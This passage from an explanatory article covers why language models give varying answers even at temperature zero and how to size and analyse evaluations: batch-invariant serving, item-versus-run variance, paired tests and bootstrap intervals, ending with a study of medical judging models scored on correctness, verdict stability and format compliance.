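In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 10²⁰. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, because graphics processors (GPUs) are much more efficient that way, and the batch size rises and falls with traffic. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the request is alone, part of the GPU would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the work. One unit computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the two results are then added. In a batch of four requests, there is enough work for every unit, so a single unit adds all four of the request's numbers from left to right.

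Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. When the request runs alone, the computer adds the numbers in pairs. 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 and 0.4 + 0.4 makes 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. In the batch of four, it adds the numbers one at a time and rounds back to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. Real rounding differences are far smaller, but a large model performs billions of operations for every token.

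A tiny difference usually has no effect, because the most likely token is far more probable than the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". In one batch, "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. In another, rounding reverses their order. At temperature zero, the model then writes "butter" instead of "eggs", and that word becomes part of the context for every later token.

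Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how often this happens. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them at a rate of six per second so that the server would batch them. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. After the first mismatch, most had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. Gond and colleagues compared the texts position by position, so one extra word would put all later words out of line. The mismatches therefore don't show that the answers contradicted each other.

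Rare flips add up in long answers. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, 90% of 100-token answers would be unchanged, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because their outputs are long. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead such models into different chains of reasoning and change their accuracy. Changing the number or version of the GPUs had similar effects to changing the batch size.

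### The Thinking Machines Lab experiment

Thinking Machines Lab argues that answers vary at temperature zero because the server processes requests in batches, and a user can't control which other requests are in the batch. For a given batch, the server's output is repeatable. An earlier common explanation was that a GPU's many units finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. But the standard operations that produce a model's next token rarely depend on which unit finishes first. For example, multiplying the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, although the units work in parallel. Willison found this argument convincing.

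To test it, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged later.

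The company then replaced the server's arithmetic operations with versions that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation because nothing else had changed, though it comes from one prompt and one model. We also learn little about correctness from the test, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions of the birthplace are right.

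Atil and colleagues had measured the effect on accuracy a year earlier, without access to the servers. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, accuracy on some tasks differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst of ten runs. Two of their observations fit the batch explanation well. Llama 3 8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server. GPT-3.5 became more stable after they trained it further on their task, possibly because no other customers used that version.

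Their study also reports a larger figure, a gap of up to 70% between best and worst performance. This is the difference between the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of the ten runs and the share answered correctly in all ten. Zhao and colleagues cite it as a gap between observed outcomes, but no two runs differed by that much. The 70% figure shows how many individual answers changed, while the 5 to 15% figure shows how far a published score might move.

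### What lowering the temperature does not fix

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran the broadest of these tests, comparing 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies on six tasks, including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. It ran each combination it tested 30 times. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as asking it once, taking a vote among several answers or searching through partial solutions. All the strategies used the same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano.

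On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the top strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs. Running each strategy once would fail to show the better one ahead almost a quarter of the time. The top model, o4-mini, beat its nearest rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of paired runs. Both figures come from this one task, and pairs with a larger gap in performance would be easier to rank.

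The researchers then changed one thing at a time to see what affected the average score and what affected the spread between runs:

| Change | Average score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 | Little difference | No change |
| Clearer prompts and better parsers | Higher | No change |
| Exact evaluation of partial solutions | Higher | Smaller |
| More reasoning effort | No reliable gain | No change |

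In ReasonBENCH, the spread at temperature zero was comparable to the spread at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Sampling can still matter. The model in the first section starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%, and temperature zero would remove nearly all of that variation because the two words are far from tied. But many of the strategies in ReasonBENCH make a long series of calls, so one early difference can change everything that follows, and some strategies also make random choices of their own. ReasonBENCH does not establish the cause of the spread, but its result is a good reason to measure the spread at temperature zero before relying on that setting for consistent answers.

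Better prompts and parsers raised scores because they removed errors that occurred in every run. A team that fixes its output-format errors should therefore expect a higher average success rate, but not necessarily less variation between runs.

The one change that reduced the spread was improving the evaluator, the part of a search strategy that judges which partial solutions are worth pursuing. The evaluator is separate from the grader, which scores the final answer. Potatmitis and colleagues tested this change on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. A program can work out exactly whether a partial solution can still succeed. When the researchers used these exact answers instead of estimates, all three search strategies they tested became more accurate and more consistent. Few real applications have a perfect evaluator, but a refund agent could, for example,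 check each proposed amount against the order record before continuing.

An inconsistent grader can also add variation. o3-mini graded the answers for one of the six tasks, Humanity's Last Exam, which is a set of very hard questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the variation they attribute to the systems may come from this grader. They could have measured how much by grading each stored answer several times.

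Their item-level analysis supports the earlier finding that averages can stay stable while results on individual items change. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variance in scores. About a quarter of the variance remained after they allowed for differences between tasks, systems and items, for systems that do better on particular items, and for the number of tokens used. They call this remainder unexplained, but given how it is calculated, it should consist mostly of the same system scoring differently on the same item in different runs.

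### Making the server repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. Such kernels are called batch-invariant. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now offer modes based on this idea.

Repeatable modes are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In the company's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM on much larger models.

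This slowdown may affect all users of a server even if only one needs repeatable output. In another of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server with 11 active requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, SGLang had to run the whole batch in the slower mode, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, appeared in January 2026 and avoids this problem. It first generates tokens in the normal, fast way, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size so that the order of additions is always the same. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system keeps the recomputed one, discards everything after it and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. LLM-42 checks only requests for repeatable output, so the server with 11 requests still produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request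 needed the check, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on seven of eight workloads.

CoRun, the system Zhao and colleagues described in August 2026, keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. Its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The fixed batch size works well for a large evaluation, which keeps most of the places occupied. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places.

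In *Vosti*, published in September 2026, Qin, Du and colleagues tested whether the existing modes are repeatable. They checked whether the model's raw scores for the next token stayed identical, to the last bit, when the server varied the batch or made other changes, such as splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored calculations from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, it passed only 193 of 296 comparisons that varied the batch, or 242 with a different set of kernels. A difference in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say such mismatches needn't be bugs. Still, a team that relies on a repeatable mode should test it with its own model.

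Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof that these variations can't change the scores, provided its assumptions about the compiler and hardware hold. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable mode or either program's normal mode. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, a design common among the largest models.

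A slowdown of this size matters less for an overnight test than for a service with customers waiting. A company that buys access to a model over the internet can't use these systems unless the provider installs one. CoRun and Vosti also guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software, so anyone who wants to replay a decision for an audit years later would have to preserve both.

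### Whether to remove the variation

Repeatability is most useful for finding faults. Suppose an agent overpays a refund, and an engineer changes the prompt and runs it again. If the second run is correct, the change may have fixed the error, or the result may be due to chance. With a repeatable server and recorded tool replies, the old prompt would produce the overpayment every time, so a correct result would have to come from the change. An auditor could also reproduce the exact text that led to a disputed decision.

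In a January 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues object to making repeatable output the norm for evaluation and everyday use, though they accept it for debugging and for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything. They distinguish identical output from two weaker goals, a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning. They think the weaker goals matter more for most applications, and that a single repeatable answer hides both what a model can do and how easily it fails.

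The paper's evidence on ability comes from tests in which models judged whether reviews and online comments were positive or sarcastic. For most of the models, greedy decoding scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than a majority vote among 16 sampled answers. These were older open models, such as Llama 2 and Phi-2. Voting alone could also account for much of the gain, so comparing greedy decoding with a single sampled answer would have been fairer. One of the paper's results charts is still marked "Placeholder", which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

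Repeatable serving doesn't require greedy decoding. If each request has its own seed, a repeatable server can sample 16 different answers today and the same 16 tomorrow. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, tested CoRun at a temperature of 0.6. The results in *Stochastic CHAOS* are therefore an argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, not against fixing the order of additions.

A model that gives a dangerous reply in 1% of sampled runs may never give it under greedy decoding, so a test that uses only greedy decoding would miss it. More generally, a repeatable answer may still be one draw from a wide distribution.

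Model B from the first section has an 80% chance of success on every item and a pass^3 of 51.2%. If its developers fix the seed and make the server repeatable, each item will keep the result of its first run. About 80 of the 100 items will then succeed every time and about 20 will fail every time, which raises pass^3 to about 80%. Model B's scores will now look like Model A's, but it will make as many errors as before. A new seed would produce a different set of about 20 failures, and a software update or a slightly reworded question could also change some of them. Voting among repeated runs would no longer help, because all the runs would agree.

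One benefit of fixing the output is that customers who send identical requests get the same answer, but customers rarely use exactly the same words. A team can debug with the seed fixed, but it should measure run-to-run robustness with a different seed for each run and the application's own temperature. If the application will use greedy decoding on a repeatable server, running the same prompt again returns the same output, so the tester has to reword the prompt or sample at a higher temperature to find out how close the model came to giving a different answer.

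## Choosing the number of test items and runs

Every repeat of a test item uses money that could pay for a new one. A team that can afford 1,000 runs could test 1,000 items once each or 100 items ten times each. The better choice depends on what the team wants to estimate, and on how much of the uncertainty in its score comes from the items and how much from the runs.

### These items or future ones

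If a model will process the same 60 standard letters every month, and those letters are the test items, only its performance on them matters. More often, the items represent a wider population, such as next year's refund requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a large, unseen population of possible items. A different draw could give a different score, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same item.

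Suppose each item has its own success probability p, and the tester draws N items and runs each one R times. A single run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of R independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/R. Let W be the mean of p(1 − p) over all items, which is the within-item variance, and let V be the variance of p from one item to the next, the between-item variance. The two sources of error are uncorrelated, so the average score on a randomly drawn item has a variance of V + W/R. Averaging over N independent items divides this by N:

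variance of the mean score = (V + W/R) / N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If only these N items matter, the variance is W/(NR). The V term disappears because no other items could have been in the test.

For pass-or-fail scores, V + W always equals m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate. A test with one run per item therefore has the same standard error for new items whether the errors are stable or random. Models A and B from the first section, with 80% accuracy on 100 items, show what repeated runs change (standard errors in percentage points):

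| | V | W | New items, one run | New items, five runs | Same items, one run | Same items, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.16 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeating the runs. Miller's example is a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so W falls to 0 but V rises to 1/4. The error of a single run is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

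### How much repeated runs improve a score

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured V and W for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site that automatically accepts or rejects each solution. They ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. They did this in March and April 2026, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it.

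The tempting analysis is to pool a model's 99 × 5 = 495 runs on one prompt and treat them as 495 independent results. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% with the more detailed prompt, with V at 0.188 and W at 0.055. The formulas give three very different intervals:

| What the interval is for | Variance | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled runs | 0.596 × 0.404 / 495 | 8.6 points |
| New problems of the same kind | (0.188 + 0.055/5) / 99 | 17.6 points |
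| These 99 problems | 0.055 / 495 | 4.1 points |

The pooled interval is wrong for either purpose. For the 14 models that Zhou and colleagues could compare fairly, it was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set. In their simulations, 95% pooled intervals contained the true population score only 60 to 72% of the time.

Pooling fails because runs on the same item are correlated. The correlation between two such runs is ρ = V/(V + W), and its median in the study was 0.744. Pooling R runs per item understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. With five runs this is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98, so the interval is too narrow by a factor of √3.98 = 1.99, close to the measured 2.05. The 495 runs provide about as much information as 125 independent results. To get a correct interval for new problems,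 a tester averages the runs on each item, then calculates the standard error from the 99 averages.

Even an unlimited number of runs could remove only the W part of the variance, reducing the total by a factor of at most 1 + W/V compared with a single run per item. The median of this maximum factor was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. The largest possible reduction in interval width for any of the 14 models was 23%. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Two runs on each of the 99 problems would narrow the median model's interval by about 7%, while the same number of runs spread over 198 problems would narrow it by 29%.

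With the correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 pairs adjacent in the ranking at the 95% level. The top three were Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.7%), o4-mini (86.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (84.0%), and any of them could plausibly be the best.

The 14% figure comes from one set of problems run at a low temperature. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, the ceiling is 3, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 42%. A pure Model B has no ceiling. Zhou and colleagues say that their method applies to other settings but their numbers may not.

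### When an item costs more than a run

New items aren't free. Someone has to write each one, check the answer and make sure the model hasn't seen it in training. If an item costs c and a run costs r, a test costs N(c + R·r). For a fixed budget, the number of runs per item that gives the smallest variance is

R* = √(W·c / (V·r))

When the team already has more items than it can afford to run, c is zero and one run per item is best. Zhou and colleagues put W/V at 0.28 for their benchmark, so five runs would be best if an item cost 88 times as much as a run. The exact number of runs matters little. If an item cost 880 times as much as a run, a team that used five runs would have an interval only 1.3% wider than the best possible. If an item cost 8.8 times as much, the interval would be 9% wider than the best possible.

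### What more items cannot show

Adding test items makes the estimate of the mean score more precise, but only repeated runs show how stable the results are on each item, and so distinguish a Model A from a Model B.

*AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, also found a steady average with unstable items. The researchers ran an agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 combinations of task and simulated user. The agent's overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet the agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on 1 and had mixed results on the other 16. A developer who wants to make the agent dependable can examine those 16 cases, which single runs could not have identified even with more items.

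A few runs reveal only the very unstable items. If the model fails an item in one run out of ten, three runs will all give the same result 73% of the time. Five runs will all agree 59% of the time, and ten runs 35%. Three runs are enough to estimate how common instability is across a test, but establishing that a particular item is stable takes far more runs, to rule out rare failures.

### Items that come in groups

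The formula assumes that items are independent, but in many tests they are not. A reading test may include several questions about the same passage, and a multilingual test may include translations of the same question into many languages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong.

Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between items in the same group to the usual calculation. On results from Anthropic models, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error for DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

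When groups are of equal size, the design effect gives a rough estimate of how much correlation within groups reduces the effective number of questions. Suppose a team writes four questions about each of 50 customer files, and results within a file have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 80 independent ones. Adding a fifth question to every file would take 50 extra questions and raise the effective number only to about 83. Adding ten new files with four questions each would take 40 extra questions and raise it to 96.

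### Comparing two models on the same items

Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. If a tester runs both models on the same items and compares their scores item by item, much of the between-item variance cancels out.

The McNemar test compares two methods' pass-or-fail results on the same items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with an old and a new method on 20 items. Both methods succeed on 7 items and both fail on 4. Only the new method succeeds on 8, and only the old one succeeds on 1. The success rate is therefore 75% for the new method and 40% for the old one.

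The 11 items with matching outcomes don't help to show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the other 9 items would be a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039

This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. When many items differ, testers often replace the coin-toss calculation with an approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, switches to the approximation at 25 differing items.

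The McNemar test gives a p-value but not the likely size of the improvement. A bootstrap over items gives a range:

1. Draw 20 items at random from the original 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep both methods' results for each drawn item together, and calculate the difference between the two success rates.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

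In this example the range is about 10 to 60 points. The new method is probably better, but 20 items are far too few to tell how much better.

The bootstrap also works for partial credit, pass^k and correctness among valid responses, where the number of valid responses changes from one resample to the next. If each item has several runs, the software draws the item with all its runs.

A large test doesn't guarantee a clear result. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two small open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gemma alone was right on 295 items and Llama alone on 249, a difference of 0.46 percentage points. This difference was significant at the 0.05 level under the approximate McNemar test (p = 0.049) but not under the exact one (p = 0.054), and the bootstrap range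 included zero, so it is a poor reason to choose Gemma over Llama.

A team can work out in advance how many items it needs. If d is the share of items on which the two models' outcomes differ, and δ is the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting, the number of items for an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% level is

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

With outcomes that differ on 15% of items, the requirement rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

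| Difference to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 |
| 5 points | 460 |
| 3 points | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 2,900 |

Standard sample-size calculators can give too few test items. Kotawala tried five on a comparison of 65% with 60% accuracy that needed 1,028 items. With three of them, a common shortcut for paired data gave only 515 items.

Grouped items can raise the required number of items much further. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found two neighbouring models 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 433 would be enough to detect this gap. Because the lead came largely from particular subjects, correcting for the grouping raised this number to 13,621. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample of many possible ones, so a team whose application covers exactly those subjects, in the same proportions, would not need it.

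Comparing more than two models raises the chance of a false alarm. Five models make ten pairs, and ten tests at the 5% level will often produce at least one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies a standard correction for this to every pair, including those the user might prefer not to report.

### Why repeated runs help comparisons more

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. It found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, run-to-run variance usually exceeded between-item variance, so averaging several runs could greatly improve a test's ability to detect differences.

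The 14% limit applies to one model's score, but Wang was studying the difference between two models on the same items. Pairing cancels much of V but none of W. Suppose a team compares two prompts for GPT-4.1, each with the variances measured above, and the prompts' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across items. The between-item variance of the difference is 2 × 0.188 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.038, and the within-item variance is 2 × 0.055 = 0.11. The ceiling is now 1 + 0.11/0.038 = 3.9, so unlimited runs would roughly halve the interval.

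HumanEval has 164 programming problems. According to Wang's figures, if two models each solve about 50% of them, an unpaired comparison with one run per problem needs a difference of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Temperature also explains part of the disagreement. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that runs contributed more variance than items at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is close to the lower of these temperatures.

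### Rankings that change between runs

Few published rankings include enough runs to show whether repeating the test would produce the same order. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings modelled on those of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Developers like to quote these ratings because they compare a model with human competitors. Five models each attempted the same eight contests three times.

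MiniMax-M2 had an average rating of 1,832 in its first run, 1,503 in its second and 1,483 in its third, a range of 349 points. Under the rating formula, a model with a 349-point lead has an 88% chance of beating its opponent. DeepSeek v3.1 rose from 1,365 in its first run to 1,580 in its third, so MiniMax-M2 led it by 467 points in the first run and trailed it by 97 in the third. Kimi K2 varied least, with a range of 29 points.

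These swings are large partly because a contest has few problems and the rating magnifies small differences. In one contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points. The choice of contests also mattered, since the same model's average rating differed by up to 1,122 points between difficulty divisions. Repeating the runs would not remove that difference.

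Scores vary less on larger tests, but a small gain can still be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software. The best and worst runs of the same agent were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These estimates account only for variation between runs, so nine runs could show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

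*Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-language models, sets a good example for developers. The team ran each model three times on each Arabic benchmark, changing only the random seed, and published the standard deviation beside the mean. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. On the least stable benchmark, a 100-question test on long documents, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. It averaged 1.3 points on a culture test with 180 questions, and 0.2 or less on large tests such as ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions.

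The formula predicts this pattern. The standard deviation between runs is √(W/N), so with 140 times as many questions it should be about 12 times smaller, falling from 3.1 points to 0.26. The small tests needn't contain unusually erratic questions to vary this much more.

The published standard deviations measure variation between runs and don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The 32-billion-parameter Jais model scored 87.5% on the culture test, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points between runs. The standard error for new questions of the same kind is about 2.4 points, nearly four times as large. Someone who treated the smaller figure as the full margin of error would infer differences between models that the test can't support.

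### From a pilot to a full test

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item. Potatmitis and colleagues used 30, but they were studying the spread in results between runs. Suppose a team runs its refund model three times on each of 100 independent items. The model succeeds three times on 60 items, twice on 12, once on 8 and never on 20, for a mean success rate of 70.7%.

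The team estimates the two variances as follows, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on an item:

W = average over items of p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1)

V = variance of p̂ between items − W/R

With three runs, each item with mixed results contributes 1/3 to the first average and every other item contributes 0, so W is 20/100 × 1/3 = 0.067. The variance of p̂ is 0.164, so V is 0.164 − 0.022 = 0.142. The 95% margin is about ±8 points for new requests and about ±3 points for these 100 items.

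Estimates of W should come from the individual item results, not from the spread of the three total scores, because the totals reduce 300 outcomes to three numbers. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs, estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the items.

If the team wants a margin of 4 points for new requests, and an item costs 10 dollars and a run 10 cents, its options include:

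| Runs per item | Items needed | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 502 | $5,070 |
| 3 | 395 | 1,185 | $4,069 |
| 7 | 365 | 2,555 | $3,906 |

The formula for the cheapest design gives 6.8 runs, but three runs cost only about 4% more in total and finish much sooner. Three runs are also enough to estimate pass^3, which can't be estimated from a single run. If the team already had 502 suitable items, the single-run design would be the cheapest way to measure the mean, and the team could then repeat a random subset of the items to measure stability.

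The team should repeat the calculation for the invalid rate, scoring each response as valid or invalid, because format failures may be much more random than wrong answers, or much less. To choose between two models, the team should run both in the pilot and estimate V and W for the difference between their scores.

Pilot estimates are rough. In the LeetCode study, the 95% interval for a model's ceiling was typically 0.54 wide with two runs and 0.39 with three, around a median of 1.34. That is precise enough to tell whether the items or the runs are the main source of uncertainty, but not to choose between six runs and seven. Zhou and colleagues also sent all five runs of a problem in one batch, so they couldn't detect changes in a provider's service over time. Spreading the runs over several days could reveal such changes at no extra cost. If the team rewrites the prompt after reading the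 pilot's failures, it needs new items for the full test, because the old ones influenced the prompt.

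## All three measures applied to medical judging models

A judging model is a language model that grades other models' responses. Teams use one when no fixed program can do the grading and people would take too long, for example to compare thousands of summaries of patients' records. A judging model can give a wrong verdict, change its verdict from run to run, or write the verdict in a format that software can't read. Most published tests concentrate on wrong verdicts, but in *Beyond Correctness* (August 2026), de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues measured all three failures on the same medical judgments.

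The researchers showed each judging model two responses to the same medical task, A and B, and asked which was better. To grade the verdicts, they needed pairs for which they already knew the better response. Expert ratings would have been expensive, so they inserted errors into answers from existing tests.

### Making pairs with a known right choice

The method requires a test with an answer key. A program makes several altered versions of the answer, scores each against the key with a fixed formula, and ranks them. It then picks two versions, presents them in random order, and records the one with the higher score as the right choice. For multiple-choice questions, one of the two is always the correct option.

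| Task | What a response contains | How the program alters it | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | Phrases from a trial report that name the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes | Adds or deletes phrases | 187 |
| MedCalc | Values from a patient's notes, placed in a medical formula | Changes a number | 839 |
| MedBullets | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Swaps in a wrong option | 308 |
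| MedQA | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Swaps in a wrong option | 1,273 |
| PubMedQA | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Swaps in a wrong option | 500 |

One MedCalc pair concerns how well a 71-year-old man's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. For men, the formula is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine level)

The correct weight, adjusted as the question explains, is 52.35 kg. With a creatinine level of 1.42, this gives a clearance of 35.33 millilitres per minute. In the other response, the program changed the weight to 52.7 kg, which gives a clearance of 35.57. The judging model should prefer the response that uses 52.35 kg.

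The program can also control the difficulty, because versions closer together in the ranking are harder to tell apart. On PICO and MedCalc, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 72% of the pairs with the smallest gaps in rank and 95% of those with the largest.

The right choice is certain only because the key and the formula define it. The two kidney results differ by less than 1%, which would hardly matter to a doctor. In a PICO pair about two nasal devices for hay fever, both responses score badly, at 0.26 and 0.21 out of 1. The first scores higher because it has "Turbuhaler", the name of one device, where the second has "Turbuhaler device". The key also lists a full stop as one of the trial's outcomes and leaves the comparison empty, although the trial compared two devices. A judging model that preferred the second response would be marked wrong even though it had made no medical mistake.

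In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors that matter more to patients, such as wrong doses and missed reasons not to give a drug. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the resulting pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. A judging model scored the two answers in each pair separately against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, it gave both answers the same score in 58% of pairs and scored the altered one higher in 11%. The criteria often didn't mention the changed fact, so the judging model didn't cause all of these failures. Still, a high score on de Oliveira and colleagues' pairs is weak evidence that a judging model would detect a dangerous dose.

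### Seven judging models, three runs per pair

De Oliveira and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and compared four training regimes:

- **Base:** the model as it comes, with no further training.
- **Fine-tuning only:** the model learned to imitate about 48,000 judgments by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers kept only judgments that had the right format and agreed with the known right choice.
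- **Reinforcement learning only:** the model judged about 27,000 pairs and received a reward of 1 for each readable, correct verdict and 0 for anything else.
- **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning:** the model went through both stages in that order.

For comparison, they tested o4-mini, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6 without further training. They call these frontier models, though all three now have stronger successors. Every model had to write out its reasoning and then give its verdict between two tags, so that software could find the verdict.

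Each model judged the 3,107 test pairs three times, with random sampling on. The paper doesn't give the temperature, which makes the run-to-run variation figures hard to reproduce. A model gets a pair right if at least two of its three verdicts are correct, so guessing would score about 0.5.

The researchers measure run-to-run robustness with v, which they call verdict variance:

v = |share of pairs right in at least one run − share of pairs right in all three runs|

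For format compliance they use ρ (the Greek letter rho), the share of errors that are invalid responses:

ρ = invalid / (invalid + valid but wrong)

Lower is better for both. The averages over the five tasks were:

| Judging model | Correctness | v | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 0.79 | 0.06 | 2.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning only | 0.69 | 0.07 | 3.6% |
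| Llama, both stages | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 0.08 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0% |

Among the Llama judges, the one trained in both stages had the best average on all three measures. Most of its gain in correctness came from PICO, where correctness rose from 0.84 to 0.94, and MedCalc, where it rose from 0.65 to 0.75. On MedQA, the largest task, correctness fell from 0.79 to 0.78, while the judge trained with fine-tuning alone scored 0.82.

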